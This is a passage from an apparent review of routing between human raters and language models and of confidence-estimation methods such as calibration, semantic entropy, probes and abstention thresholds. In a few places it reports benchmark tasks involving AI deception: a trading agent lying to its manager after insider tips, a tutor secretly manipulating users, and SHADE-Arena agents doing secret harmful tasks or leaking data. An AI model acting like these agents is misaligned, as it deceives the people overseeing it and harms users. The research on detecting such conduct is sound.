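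In another set of questions, people and Sonnet judged whether an AI trading agent that had received insider tips was deceptive in its report to its manager. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive that people classified correctly, and people called two honest reports deceptive that Sonnet classified correctly. Sonnet caught every deceptive report that people caught, plus four that they missed.

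Each CulturalBench question has four proposed answers, and exactly one is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements that one side got right. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 such disagreements. A router could use this pattern by counting the answers Sonnet marked as true. But an operator might get much of the same benefit without any help from people by telling the model that usually only one answer is true.

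*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier 2026 preprint by an overlapping team (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), found other differences in what people and models get right. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 crowd workers on 1,886 questions from nine sources. In one source, where a chat tutor was secretly trying to manipulate its user, people caught tutors that coaxed out a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. In transcripts of AI agents at work, people noticed what looked like everyday fraud, while the model flagged wrong amounts buried in routine operations. Several of the other sources had only 5 to 14 questions that people alone got right, too few to establish a pattern.

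### An older comparison with quiz players

Quiz players provided a much larger sample of human answers. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, compared 155 experienced players with about 70 systems, using more than 300,000 responses to Quizbowl questions. A Quizbowl question is a series of clues, usually five, that starts with the hardest and ends with a giveaway. The researchers made several questions from each original by showing only the first clue, then the first two, and so on, which produced 3,042 questions in total.

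They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method that test designers use to measure the skill of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

σ(skill − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If skill is one unit higher, it is 73%. A single number for skill cannot describe a player who is good at history and bad at science, so the researchers' method, CAIMIRA, gives each player or system five skills. A language model converts the question's text into numbers, and from these CAIMIRA computes how difficult the question is on each of the five dimensions and how relevant each dimension is. The relevance weights add up to 1. The chance of a right answer is then

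σ(sum over the five dimensions of relevance × (skill − difficulty))

Suppose an invented question has weights of 0.8 for indirect clues and 0.2 for science, with a difficulty of 1 on both. A player with a skill of 2 on indirect clues and 0 on science gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is a 65% chance of being right. A model with skills of 0 and 3 gets −0.4, or 40%. If the weights are swapped, the player's chance falls to 35% and the model's rises to 80%. Because the method derives the difficulties and weights from the question's text, it can estimate who is more likely to be right on a question nobody has answered yet, which is what learning to defer requires. However, a new model has to answer many questions before the method can estimate its skills.

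The training procedure produced the five dimensions automatically, and the researchers named them afterwards by looking at which questions scored high on each. People were strongest on what the researchers called abductive recall, where the clues might describe a scene from a novel without naming anyone in it. The largest language models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B, did best on questions about specific events and people, for example who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle.

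These results are now mainly of historical interest. The questions have been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training. Few players had answered enough questions to be analysed individually, so the researchers grouped them into 20 artificial players. Each artificial player consisted of 1, 5, 10 or 15 people and gave their majority answer, so most of the "human" results describe teams. Even in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo matched individual players on the hard indirect questions.

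The factual questions on which people do better have also changed with newer models. Xu and colleagues found 12 questions in the FACTS collection that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong. All 12 could be answered with a single fact that anyone could look up, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better on questions that required a chain of several facts. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 89.2% of the FACTS questions in Shi and colleagues' test, compared with 80.4% for the committees.

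### How little the routers recovered

Shi and colleagues tried three routing policies based on confidence scores. The first used the answer from whichever side, human or model, was more confident. The second used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to estimate how likely each side was to be right. They varied the collection, the kind of confidence score, how it was rescaled, and the pairing of model and raters, for 260 configurations in all. For each configuration they reported the policy that did best on the test questions, which biases the results in favor of routing. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

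That average gives a configuration with 58 questions the same weight as one with 1,227. When all the test questions are pooled, routing between Sonnet and unaided people did a little better. The best policy scored 68.0%, 0.9 points more than Sonnet alone, and the researchers' error margin for that gain excludes zero. Most of the gain came from the cultural and factual questions, but the policy lost accuracy on the puzzles, the user preferences and the fairness questions. It achieved less than a tenth of the 12.1-point gain possible with a perfect router.

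One reason is that Sonnet was fully confident in many of its mistakes on the robot tasks. The researchers measured its confidence by how often its five answers agreed, and it wrongly accepted many unsafe tasks all five times. The policy that compared human and model confidence resolved ties in the model's favour, so it discarded 39 human corrections. With unaided people, none of the three policies scored above 79.3% on these tasks, although the committees alone scored 84.7%.

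A model's uncertainty is also a poor sign that a person will do better. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers to a cultural question agreed, people were right in 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 17. On puzzles with the same level of uncertainty, Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11. Some routers rarely deferred to people. With Gemini, the policy that predicted each side's chance of being right chose the model every time, so it never deferred on the 418 questions that only the people got right.

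Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by subject matter. They turned the patterns from Xu and colleagues' study into instructions, such as sending simple lookups to people and long agent transcripts to the model. GPT-5.4-mini then read each question and used the instructions to choose between its own answer and the committee's. Compared with always using the model, this gained 4.6 points on Liar's Bench and lost 6.9 on CulturalBench. On average it lost about one point, which chance could explain, so the patterns from Xu and colleagues' tasks did not carry over to these.

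Routers trained on the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did no better. One of them learned directly from examples of whether people or Qwen had been right, using only the question. It sent 95.8% of questions to people, largely because people were better than Qwen on most of the collections. It beat both people and Qwen on two of the eight collections, but not by enough to rule out chance.

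Xu and colleagues' own routers had a harder task, because their model was much better than their raters. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority of the raters on 49.9%. The opportunity was 8.9%. If that share holds for the test questions, the override risk was about 28%, and a router had to be roughly three times as likely to hand over a case that only people got right as one that only the model got right. For Sonnet and the committees, the required ratio was 1.2.

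The routers that Xu and colleagues fitted to their data sent 93% to 99% of the questions to the model. The best router scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true effect of that size, so the study cannot show whether routing helped. Their earlier work on fact-checking, led by Rishub Jain, reported a larger gain. The model scored 87.7% alone, people scored 80.6%, and the two combined scored 89.3%.

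*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review, found a similar pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI on their own, and fell short of it when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content. In most of these experiments a person saw the system's output and then made the final choice, so the review is better evidence about giving people advice than about routing. The experiments also mostly predate today's language models. Still, the gains and losses fit the formulas. If the AI is better, the override risk is larger than the opportunity, and people who overrule it without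 knowing where it fails will lose more than they gain.

### Experts and stronger models

The raters in both recent studies were crowd workers, and Xu and colleagues expect that experts would change the results. On graduate-level science questions, their raters' majority answer scored 44.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%, which is weak evidence of how a chemist would compare with the model. A claims handler also has the customer's file, which the assistant may lack. For such work, crowd workers' results probably understate how often people are right when models are wrong.

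The studies also overstate the benefit of deferral, because they count the joint answer of three people, whereas a company that defers a case usually sends it to one. On the factual questions in Shi and colleagues' test, the committees scored 80.4%, but individual raters averaged only 71.2%. The number of raters once even reversed a result. In an early version of the data, each factual question had about seven answers from unaided raters and about three from raters with help from a model, so the model's help appeared to do harm until the researchers discarded the extra answers.

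Some of the human answers may also have drawn on AI. Xu and colleagues let their raters consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. Shi and colleagues banned outside help for the robot tasks, but they found no rule on web searches in the other instructions they checked, and they do not know which raters searched. Raters who ask a chatbot will tend to repeat a model's mistakes, which makes the opportunity look smaller than it would be with people working alone.

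Raters who were given up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with its reasons for each, were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. By the formula, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned raters to the two groups at random, so part of the difference may have causes other than Sonnet's help.

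The answer keys can also be wrong. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent has an official task and a secret harmful one, and Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed the secret task. An agent that tried and failed is therefore labelled innocent, and a person who finds it suspicious is marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found at least one transcript in which the agent had leaked data but the answer key apparently counted it as innocent. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, a wrong key credits the wrong one, so an opportunity is counted as an override risk or vice versa.

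The models were not the strongest of their time either. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-sized one. The opportunity can never exceed the model's error rate. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of factual questions correctly, which left people at most 1.7% to correct, and Xu and colleagues dropped that set from their routing tests. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial model scored below 70%. Their most common reason for rejecting a task was that the model already did too well, for example 95.8% at finding hidden backdoors in code. The 12.7% opportunity therefore applies to tasks that are difficult for models, and it is weak evidence about an assistant's ordinary workload.

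Comparing Sonnet with Qwen3.5-9B suggests what happens as models improve, because the human answers were the same and the questions were nearly the same. The opportunity was smaller with Sonnet than with Qwen on all eight collections. For example, it was 10.9% instead of 19.9% on CulturalBench, and 6.9% instead of 17.2% on the fairness questions. The gain over the better source does not have to shrink at the same rate. On CulturalBench it was 10.2 points with Qwen and 10.9 with Sonnet, because people were much better than Qwen and only a little worse than Sonnet. The gain tends to be largest when people and the model are about equally good, and once the model is clearly better than the people who check it, each further improvement leaves them less to correct.

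That decline is not inevitable when the person has information the model lacks. If the answer to the cellar question depends on what a plumber told the claims handler on the phone, the handler can correct the assistant however good the model becomes, as long as the system recognises such questions.

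## Estimating whether an answer is right

To send the right questions to a claims handler, the system has to estimate which of its answers are wrong before anyone checks them. Researchers have based this estimate on the model's word probabilities, its statements about its own answers, the network's internal activations, the agreement among repeated answers, and objections generated by other models. Each can yield a confidence score, though a score that is good in one way can be useless in another.

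### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches a score of 0.7 to every answer. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to withhold, because every answer falls on the same side of any threshold.

These scores lack discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The assistant that always gives 0.7 gets 0.5, no better than chance, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The imaginary assistant introduced earlier gave six right answers and four wrong ones. The right answer scores higher in 20 of the 24 right-wrong pairs, so its AUROC is 0.83.

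That assistant is less well calibrated. Its scores average 0.71, but only 60% of its answers are right. Halving every score would lower the average to 0.36, which would make the calibration worse but leave the AUROC unchanged. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25.

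An operator needs only discrimination to withhold the most doubtful fifth of the answers. Following Chow's rule and declining below 80% also requires that answers scored at 80% be right about 80% of the time. Kamath and colleagues point out that the two qualities are connected. If the scores are too high on questions about floods but accurate on questions about burglary, wrong answers about floods will outrank right answers about burglary.

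Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. The operator marks a sample of answers as right or wrong and fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve,

probability of being right = 1/(1 + e^(−(a × score + b)))

and chooses a and b to fit the sample. Two numbers need little data, but the curve fits badly if the true relation has another shape. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls as the score rises, and it merges neighbouring answers that are out of order. Of the ten answers in the example, the three with the highest scores are all right, so they get a probability of 100%. The next three include one mistake and get 67%, the next two get 50%, and the last two, both wrong, get 0%. Claiming certainty on the strength of three answers is plainly rash, which is why isotonic regression needs more data. Neither method can lift a right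 answer above a wrong one that outranked it.

A third repair, temperature scaling, divides the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities by a constant. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their models appeared very badly calibrated after training on human ratings, and that dividing by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In a choice between two options, a constant of 2.5 lowers a probability of 99% to 86%.

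### What each signal needs

The signals differ in the access they require and in what they cost to run.

| Signal | Access | Extra cost per question | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Output probabilities | None | The same answer has many wordings |
| Trained calibrator | Usually output probabilities, plus marked answers | Almost none | Questions differ from the marked ones |
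| Stated confidence | Text only | A short reply | The model gives high numbers to right and wrong answers alike |
| P(True), the model's estimate that its answer is true | Probability of one word | A short reply | The model finds its own mistakes plausible |
| P(IK), its estimate that it knows the answer | Full model, plus marked answers | Almost none | Questions differ from the marked ones |
| Probe on hidden states | Hidden states, plus marked answers | Almost none | Questions differ from the marked ones |
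| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several full answers | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Semantic entropy | Text only in its simpler form | Several full answers and comparisons between them | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Questioning by other models | Text only | Several replies from one or more models | The models share a mistake, or one talks another out of a right answer |

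A company that rents a model from a provider cannot use many methods for estimating whether an answer is right if the provider does not disclose the model's probabilities or hidden states. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods on medical consultations, of which 16 need this information and 11 need only the model's text.

### Word probabilities and trained calibrators

The score that needs the least computation uses probabilities that the model already produces. For a label or a multiple-choice letter, it is the probability of the most likely option. For a sentence, a program can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But this penalises longer sentences. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%, and twenty give 12%, although no single token is more doubtful. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting the result back to a probability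 gives 90% for both sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

The correction does not separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on replies that say the policy covers the cellar, but split it among "Yes", "It does" and "Your policy covers this", so that each reply looks doubtful. Having the model choose from lettered options avoids this problem. The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when it could see the options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell because the model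 chose that option too rarely. Including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not help, which suggests that adding "I don't know" to a list of options may not be enough to make a model abstain when it should.

Before chat models, researchers tried to improve on the plain maximum probability with a calibrator, a second program that predicts whether the first one is right. Kamath and colleagues built one for a model trained on SQuAD and tested on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from an unfamiliar dataset. The model's probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions. The calibrator was a random forest, a vote among many simple decision trees. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset.

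With the calibrator, the system answered 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the raw probabilities. A calibrator that had seen only SQuAD reached 54%, so examples of unfamiliar questions helped even though they came from a different dataset than the test. A perfect ranking would have allowed the system to answer 75%. Without a calibrator, the system reached 57% by averaging 30 runs of the model, each with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

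Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared such methods on 17 datasets and found that none consistently and considerably beat the maximum probability. They measured the area under each method's risk-coverage curve, which plots selective error at every level of coverage. A smaller area is better. On familiar questions about whether one sentence follows from another, dropout reduced the area by only 0.28 points on average. On questions designed to fool a detector of duplicate questions, it increased the area by 1.76 points. A calibrator that read the whole text did worse than the maximum probability almost everywhere. All the calibrators had learned only from familiar data, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

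Both studies used BERT, a model far smaller than today's chat models, so their numbers are outdated. Their choice of baseline is still sound, since a signal that takes ten times the compute should at least beat one that takes no extra compute.

### Asking the model

A chat model can also report its confidence in words or numbers. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the researchers showed a model the question and its full answer, then asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A reasoning model can rate its confidence after it finishes reasoning. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a version of this with ten levels, each covering a range of probabilities.

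The wording of a request for a model's confidence affects the estimate it gives. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to spread probability over all the possible answers instead of rating a single guess, which forces the model to consider alternatives. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, their method matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with about a sixth of the computation.

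A confidence score doesn't help if the model gives the same score to right and wrong answers. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, asked ChatGPT for the probability that its guess was correct and used separate questions to set a threshold for abstaining. On three of four tests, the system declined almost no questions. Its F1 score for abstaining, which is high only if a method withholds most wrong answers and few right ones, was 0.01 or less out of 1 on those tests. If the provider discloses the model's output probabilities, a program can compute a finer score from the same request. Suppose the model must write one digit for its confidence, where 8 means 0.8 to 0.9, and it gives 8 a probability of 60%, 9 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 10%. The average of the three ranges' midpoints (0.85, 0.95 and 0.55), weighted by these probabilities, is 0.85. *On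 the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this formula.

Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True). Without worked examples, the scores clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Results improved further when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them, though the gain was smaller for long answers, such as computer programs, than for short ones.

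Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, because a model's own mistakes are sentences to which it has just assigned a high probability. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were still right much more often than the rest, and this gap in accuracy grew with model size.

P(True) doesn't measure whether the user has supplied enough information, which is the problem in the flooded cellar example. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) therefore proposes a variant in which the model judges whether the conversation so far is sufficient to make the proposed answer the only correct one. An assistant that guesses "yes" before learning which policy the customer holds should score low on this variant, however plausible the guess.

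### Learning from the model's own record

A system can save computation by not generating an answer when it can predict that the model will get it wrong. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to make this prediction with a score called P(IK), the probability that "I know". They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question alone.

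On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a story, where the model's scores were uniformly low. P(IK) ranked the arithmetic questions better than the trivia questions but had a worse Brier score on them (0.19 versus 0.15), which shows that a score can rank questions well without being well calibrated. Adding arithmetic, stories and Python to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.85 on stories, but only to 0.75 on word problems, which were still missing from the training data.

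P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for anyone. In a test of this, two models of similar ability that had learned from different text were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's, but the effect was small. The labels can also misrepresent what a model knows. A model that picks at random when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four, so most of its labels will mark it as knowing the answer.

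A probe applies the same idea with less computation. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To build a probe, a researcher records the hidden states for a few hundred or a few thousand answers marked right or wrong, then fits a simple classifier to predict the mark from the hidden states. The language model is left unchanged, and running the classifier on a new answer takes almost no computation.

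Probes, like P(IK) and calibrators, do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found this with a probe trained on the last hidden state when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, add that a hidden state mixes many signals, so an operator cannot easily tell why a probe flagged a problem. They also doubt that anyone can collect examples of all the ways users ask badly formed questions.

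### Sampling several answers

Methods based on sampling don't need labeled answers. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measures how much the replies differ. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples that match a given answer. Matching is easy when the answer is a number or a letter, but when it is a sentence, the program has to determine whether "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are the same answer.

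Semantic entropy, developed at the University of Oxford, handles sentences in three steps. First, the model writes ten answers. Second, a language model compares them and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Third, a formula measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum over the groups of p × ln p)

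where p is the probability of each group. The full method computes p from the token probabilities. The simpler, "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group, so it works with text alone. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the cellar ten times. In seven answers it says that the policy covers the damage, in two that it does not, and in one that it covers only burst pipes. The entropy, in nats because the logarithm is natural, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. Unlike agreement, entropy also depends on how the less common answers are split, as the table shows.

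| How ten answers divide by meaning | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| Ten different meanings | 0.1 | 2.30 |

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) prefers plain agreement because it needs less computation and captures much of the same information. The table suggests that the choice matters most when the largest group is small.

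Suppose the insurer has stopped covering floods since the model's training text was collected, but the assistant says ten times out of ten that the policy covers the damage. The entropy is 0 and the agreement is 100%, but every answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes that a model has learned from its training text and repeats consistently. The same limit applied to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted many unsafe robot tasks in all five attempts.

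The method can also raise false alarms. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The comparison put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high although the answers did not conflict.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for both P(True) and entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning, and 0.69 for the probe. The test counted all wrong answers, including the repeated ones that the method cannot detect, so arbitrary errors must have been a large part of these models' mistakes. The models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors when given them.

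In a test on longer texts, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, which were split into 150 claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again detected false claims better than P(True) overall, although P(True) did slightly better once the system withheld more than a fifth of the claims. Checking a single sentence this way takes a dozen or more extra model calls.

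### Questioning by other models

Feng and colleagues doubted that a model can reliably assess its own answers, so they had other models challenge those answers in two ways, called Cooperate and Compete. In Cooperate, several models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model uses the comments to decide whether to accept it. The model that proposed the answer can also act as the reviewers, after first writing background passages on different subjects. In Compete, other models invent alternative answers, each with a supporting passage. The first model reads the passage and answers again. If it changes its answer in most of the trials, the system abstains.

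"Don't Hallucinate, Abstain" tested two methods, Cooperate and Compete, with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on four sets of questions. It measured abstain accuracy, the share of decisions in which the system either gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. One of the two methods did better than all 11 other methods in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Neither needed answers already marked as right or wrong.

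Persuasive passages can also make a model give up a right answer. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the answers that Compete kept when run with ChatGPT were right 94% of the time. But the system withheld so many right answers that only 49% of its decisions to answer or withhold were right, compared with about 67% if it had answered every question. Reviewers also help less if they share the first model's mistakes, as Sonnet and Gemini often did.

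### What holds up in reasoning models

An error detector can also use a reasoning model's trace, which is the working the model writes out. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. In the paper's method, trace inversion, a model reads only the trace and reconstructs the question. If the user asked "Does my policy cover the water damage in my cellar?" and the reconstruction is "Does a typical home policy cover water damage?", the model has assumed that the user's policy is typical, and the system should abstain.

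Three tests compare the two questions, and the majority decides. One measures how similar the sentences are, one uses a language model to compare their intent, and one uses a model trained to detect unsupported text. The similarity measure did best on mathematics, where an invented detail visibly changes the question. In an example about a grandson and his grandfather, it missed the change from "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" to "Who is more likely to not be comfortable using the phone?" The model for unsupported text detected the change.

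Across nine datasets and four models, trace inversion beat five other methods in 33 of 36 combinations. Its abstain accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 58% for Compete, the best of the others. On datasets that included unanswerable questions, trace inversion scored only 3 to 7 points lower than on comparable datasets without them, while the other methods scored 14 to 20 points lower on average. Telling the models to write out their steps lowered the other methods' scores by about 2 points, so writing out a trace did not by itself explain trace inversion's advantage.

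These results leave two doubts. The method was compared with token probability, stated confidence, asking the model whether its answer was true, Cooperate and Compete, but not with semantic entropy, agreement or probes. It is also unclear why the method works so well on ordinary knowledge questions, where a model can understand the question perfectly and still get the answer wrong. For example, if a model invents a date for a stranger's birthday, someone who reads the trace will still reconstruct the right question.

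The trace also contains plain expressions of doubt. Xie and colleagues compared traces from four reasoning models on solvable mathematics problems with traces on the same problems after removing a necessary detail. They extracted 102 phrases typical of the unsolvable versions, such as "impossible to determine". Their program uses only the text of the trace, counting these phrases as the model works and stopping the model when they become unusually frequent. The researchers report better reliability and less wasted computation, especially in mathematics. Because the phrases come from problems with missing information, they are better suited to detecting bad questions than wrong answers to good ones. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, the length of the trace, which is also easy to compute, was a helpful signal for Qwen3 but not for o3.

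Reasoning models are less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* had models answer each question several times and averaged the stated confidence of the attempts that gave the most common answer. The expected calibration error was 18 points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Training for honest confidence reduced these errors to 10 and 18 points, which narrowed the gap from 13 points to 8.

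*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods most directly. It tests average token probability, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe on three sets of factual questions, using three models, one of which (Qwen3-8B) is a reasoning model. Token probability was the weakest signal. The researchers used each method to withhold the same number of answers. Averaged over all models and datasets, 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld using token probability.

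They then trained the models further, with a reward for each right answer and a penalty for anything else. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but on Llama-3.1-8B, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers. Kadavath and colleagues had observed that such training concentrates a model's output on whatever earns the most reward, which could make repeated answers agree whether or not they are right. The probe's ranking worsened less because the researchers fitted the probe again to each trained model. The table gives Qwen3-8B's selective error in percent, at the same coverage for both signals.

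| Questions | Coverage | Semantic entropy, before training | Probe, before training | Semantic entropy, after training | Probe, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 50 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 40.8 | 33.3 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things, many obscure) | 20 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 78 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 |

Before the extra training, the two signals were about equal. Afterwards, the probe was clearly better on the search queries, slightly better on trivia and slightly worse on PopQA. The tests used short factual questions and small models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the signals would work when a large model drafts a legal opinion. Zhang and colleagues did not test stated confidence or trace inversion, and no study described here compares all the signals on the same reasoning model.

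On this evidence, semantic entropy has the best support for an operator who sees only text and can pay for ten answers per question. An operator with access to the hidden states can get similar or better results from a probe at a fraction of the running cost. A probe also has some chance of catching errors that the model repeats, since its training data can include, for example, many wrong answers about flood cover. But someone has to mark those answers as right or wrong before the probe is trained, and mark new ones when the provider retrains the model.

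## Choosing when the model should decline

A confidence score ranks answers, but someone still has to choose the score below which the model declines. The choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and on how much evidence the operator has about the scores.

### A rule from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

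p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

This is above 0, and so better than declining, when

p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 3, one mistake cancels three right answers, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

A wrong guess in a trivia app does little harm. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, and declining scores zero, the model should answer when its confidence is above 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A mistake about a child's dose of a drug might outweigh 99 right answers, which raises the threshold to 99%. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore answer the trivia question and decline the one about the dose.

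Chow's rule is equivalent but uses different units. Declining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a mistake scores 1 + k points less, so if declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, k = 4.

Declining can also have drawbacks, for example when the customer has to phone the insurer instead. If the penalty for declining is d points, the confidence threshold for answering falls to (k − d)/(1 + k), which is 70% when k = 3 and d = 0.2. When a person takes over the case, d depends on how accurate and how expensive that person is.

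A confidence threshold sets the minimum chance of being right for each answer, not the average across answers. With a threshold of 75%, most answers may have a 95% chance of being right, so the selective error (the error rate among answered questions) can be far below 25%. Without calibrated scores, the operator has to find the threshold from examples marked right or wrong.

### Reading a threshold off marked answers

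The operator collects questions that were not used to build the system, has someone mark the system's answers as right or wrong, and sorts the answers by confidence. She then lowers the threshold one answer at a time and records the coverage and the selective error at each step. Plotting selective error against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

The table shows some steps for 20 invented answers, of which 14 are right. The mistakes are in places 5, 12, 15, 17, 18 and 20.

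| Answers given, most confident first | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error | Points if k = 0.25 | Points if k = 3 | Points if k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | 20% | 3.75 | 1 | −95 |
| 11 | 1 | 55% | 9% | 9.75 | 7 | −89 |
| 12 | 2 | 60% | 17% | 9.5 | 4 | −188 |
| 16 | 3 | 80% | 19% | 12.25 | 4 | −284 |
| 19 | 5 | 95% | 26% | 12.75 | −1 | −481 |
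| 20 | 6 | 100% | 30% | 12.5 | −4 | −580 |

An operator who wants as many answers as possible with a selective error of at most 10% sets the threshold just below the score of answer 11. Someone who maximises points with k = 3 sets the same threshold. The trivia app does best by giving 19 answers, and the drug assistant by giving four.

Twenty answers are far too few to rely on. One mistake in 11 answers is an error rate of 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 41%. With 100 mistakes in 1,100 answers, it would run from about 7% to 11%. The drug assistant's four right answers prove almost nothing, since guessing by coin flip would get all four right one time in 16. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the operator needs about 300 answers in a row without a mistake. Choosing the threshold with the best result also adds bias, because that result is probably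 partly luck. Testing the chosen threshold on a second set of marked answers gives a fairer estimate.

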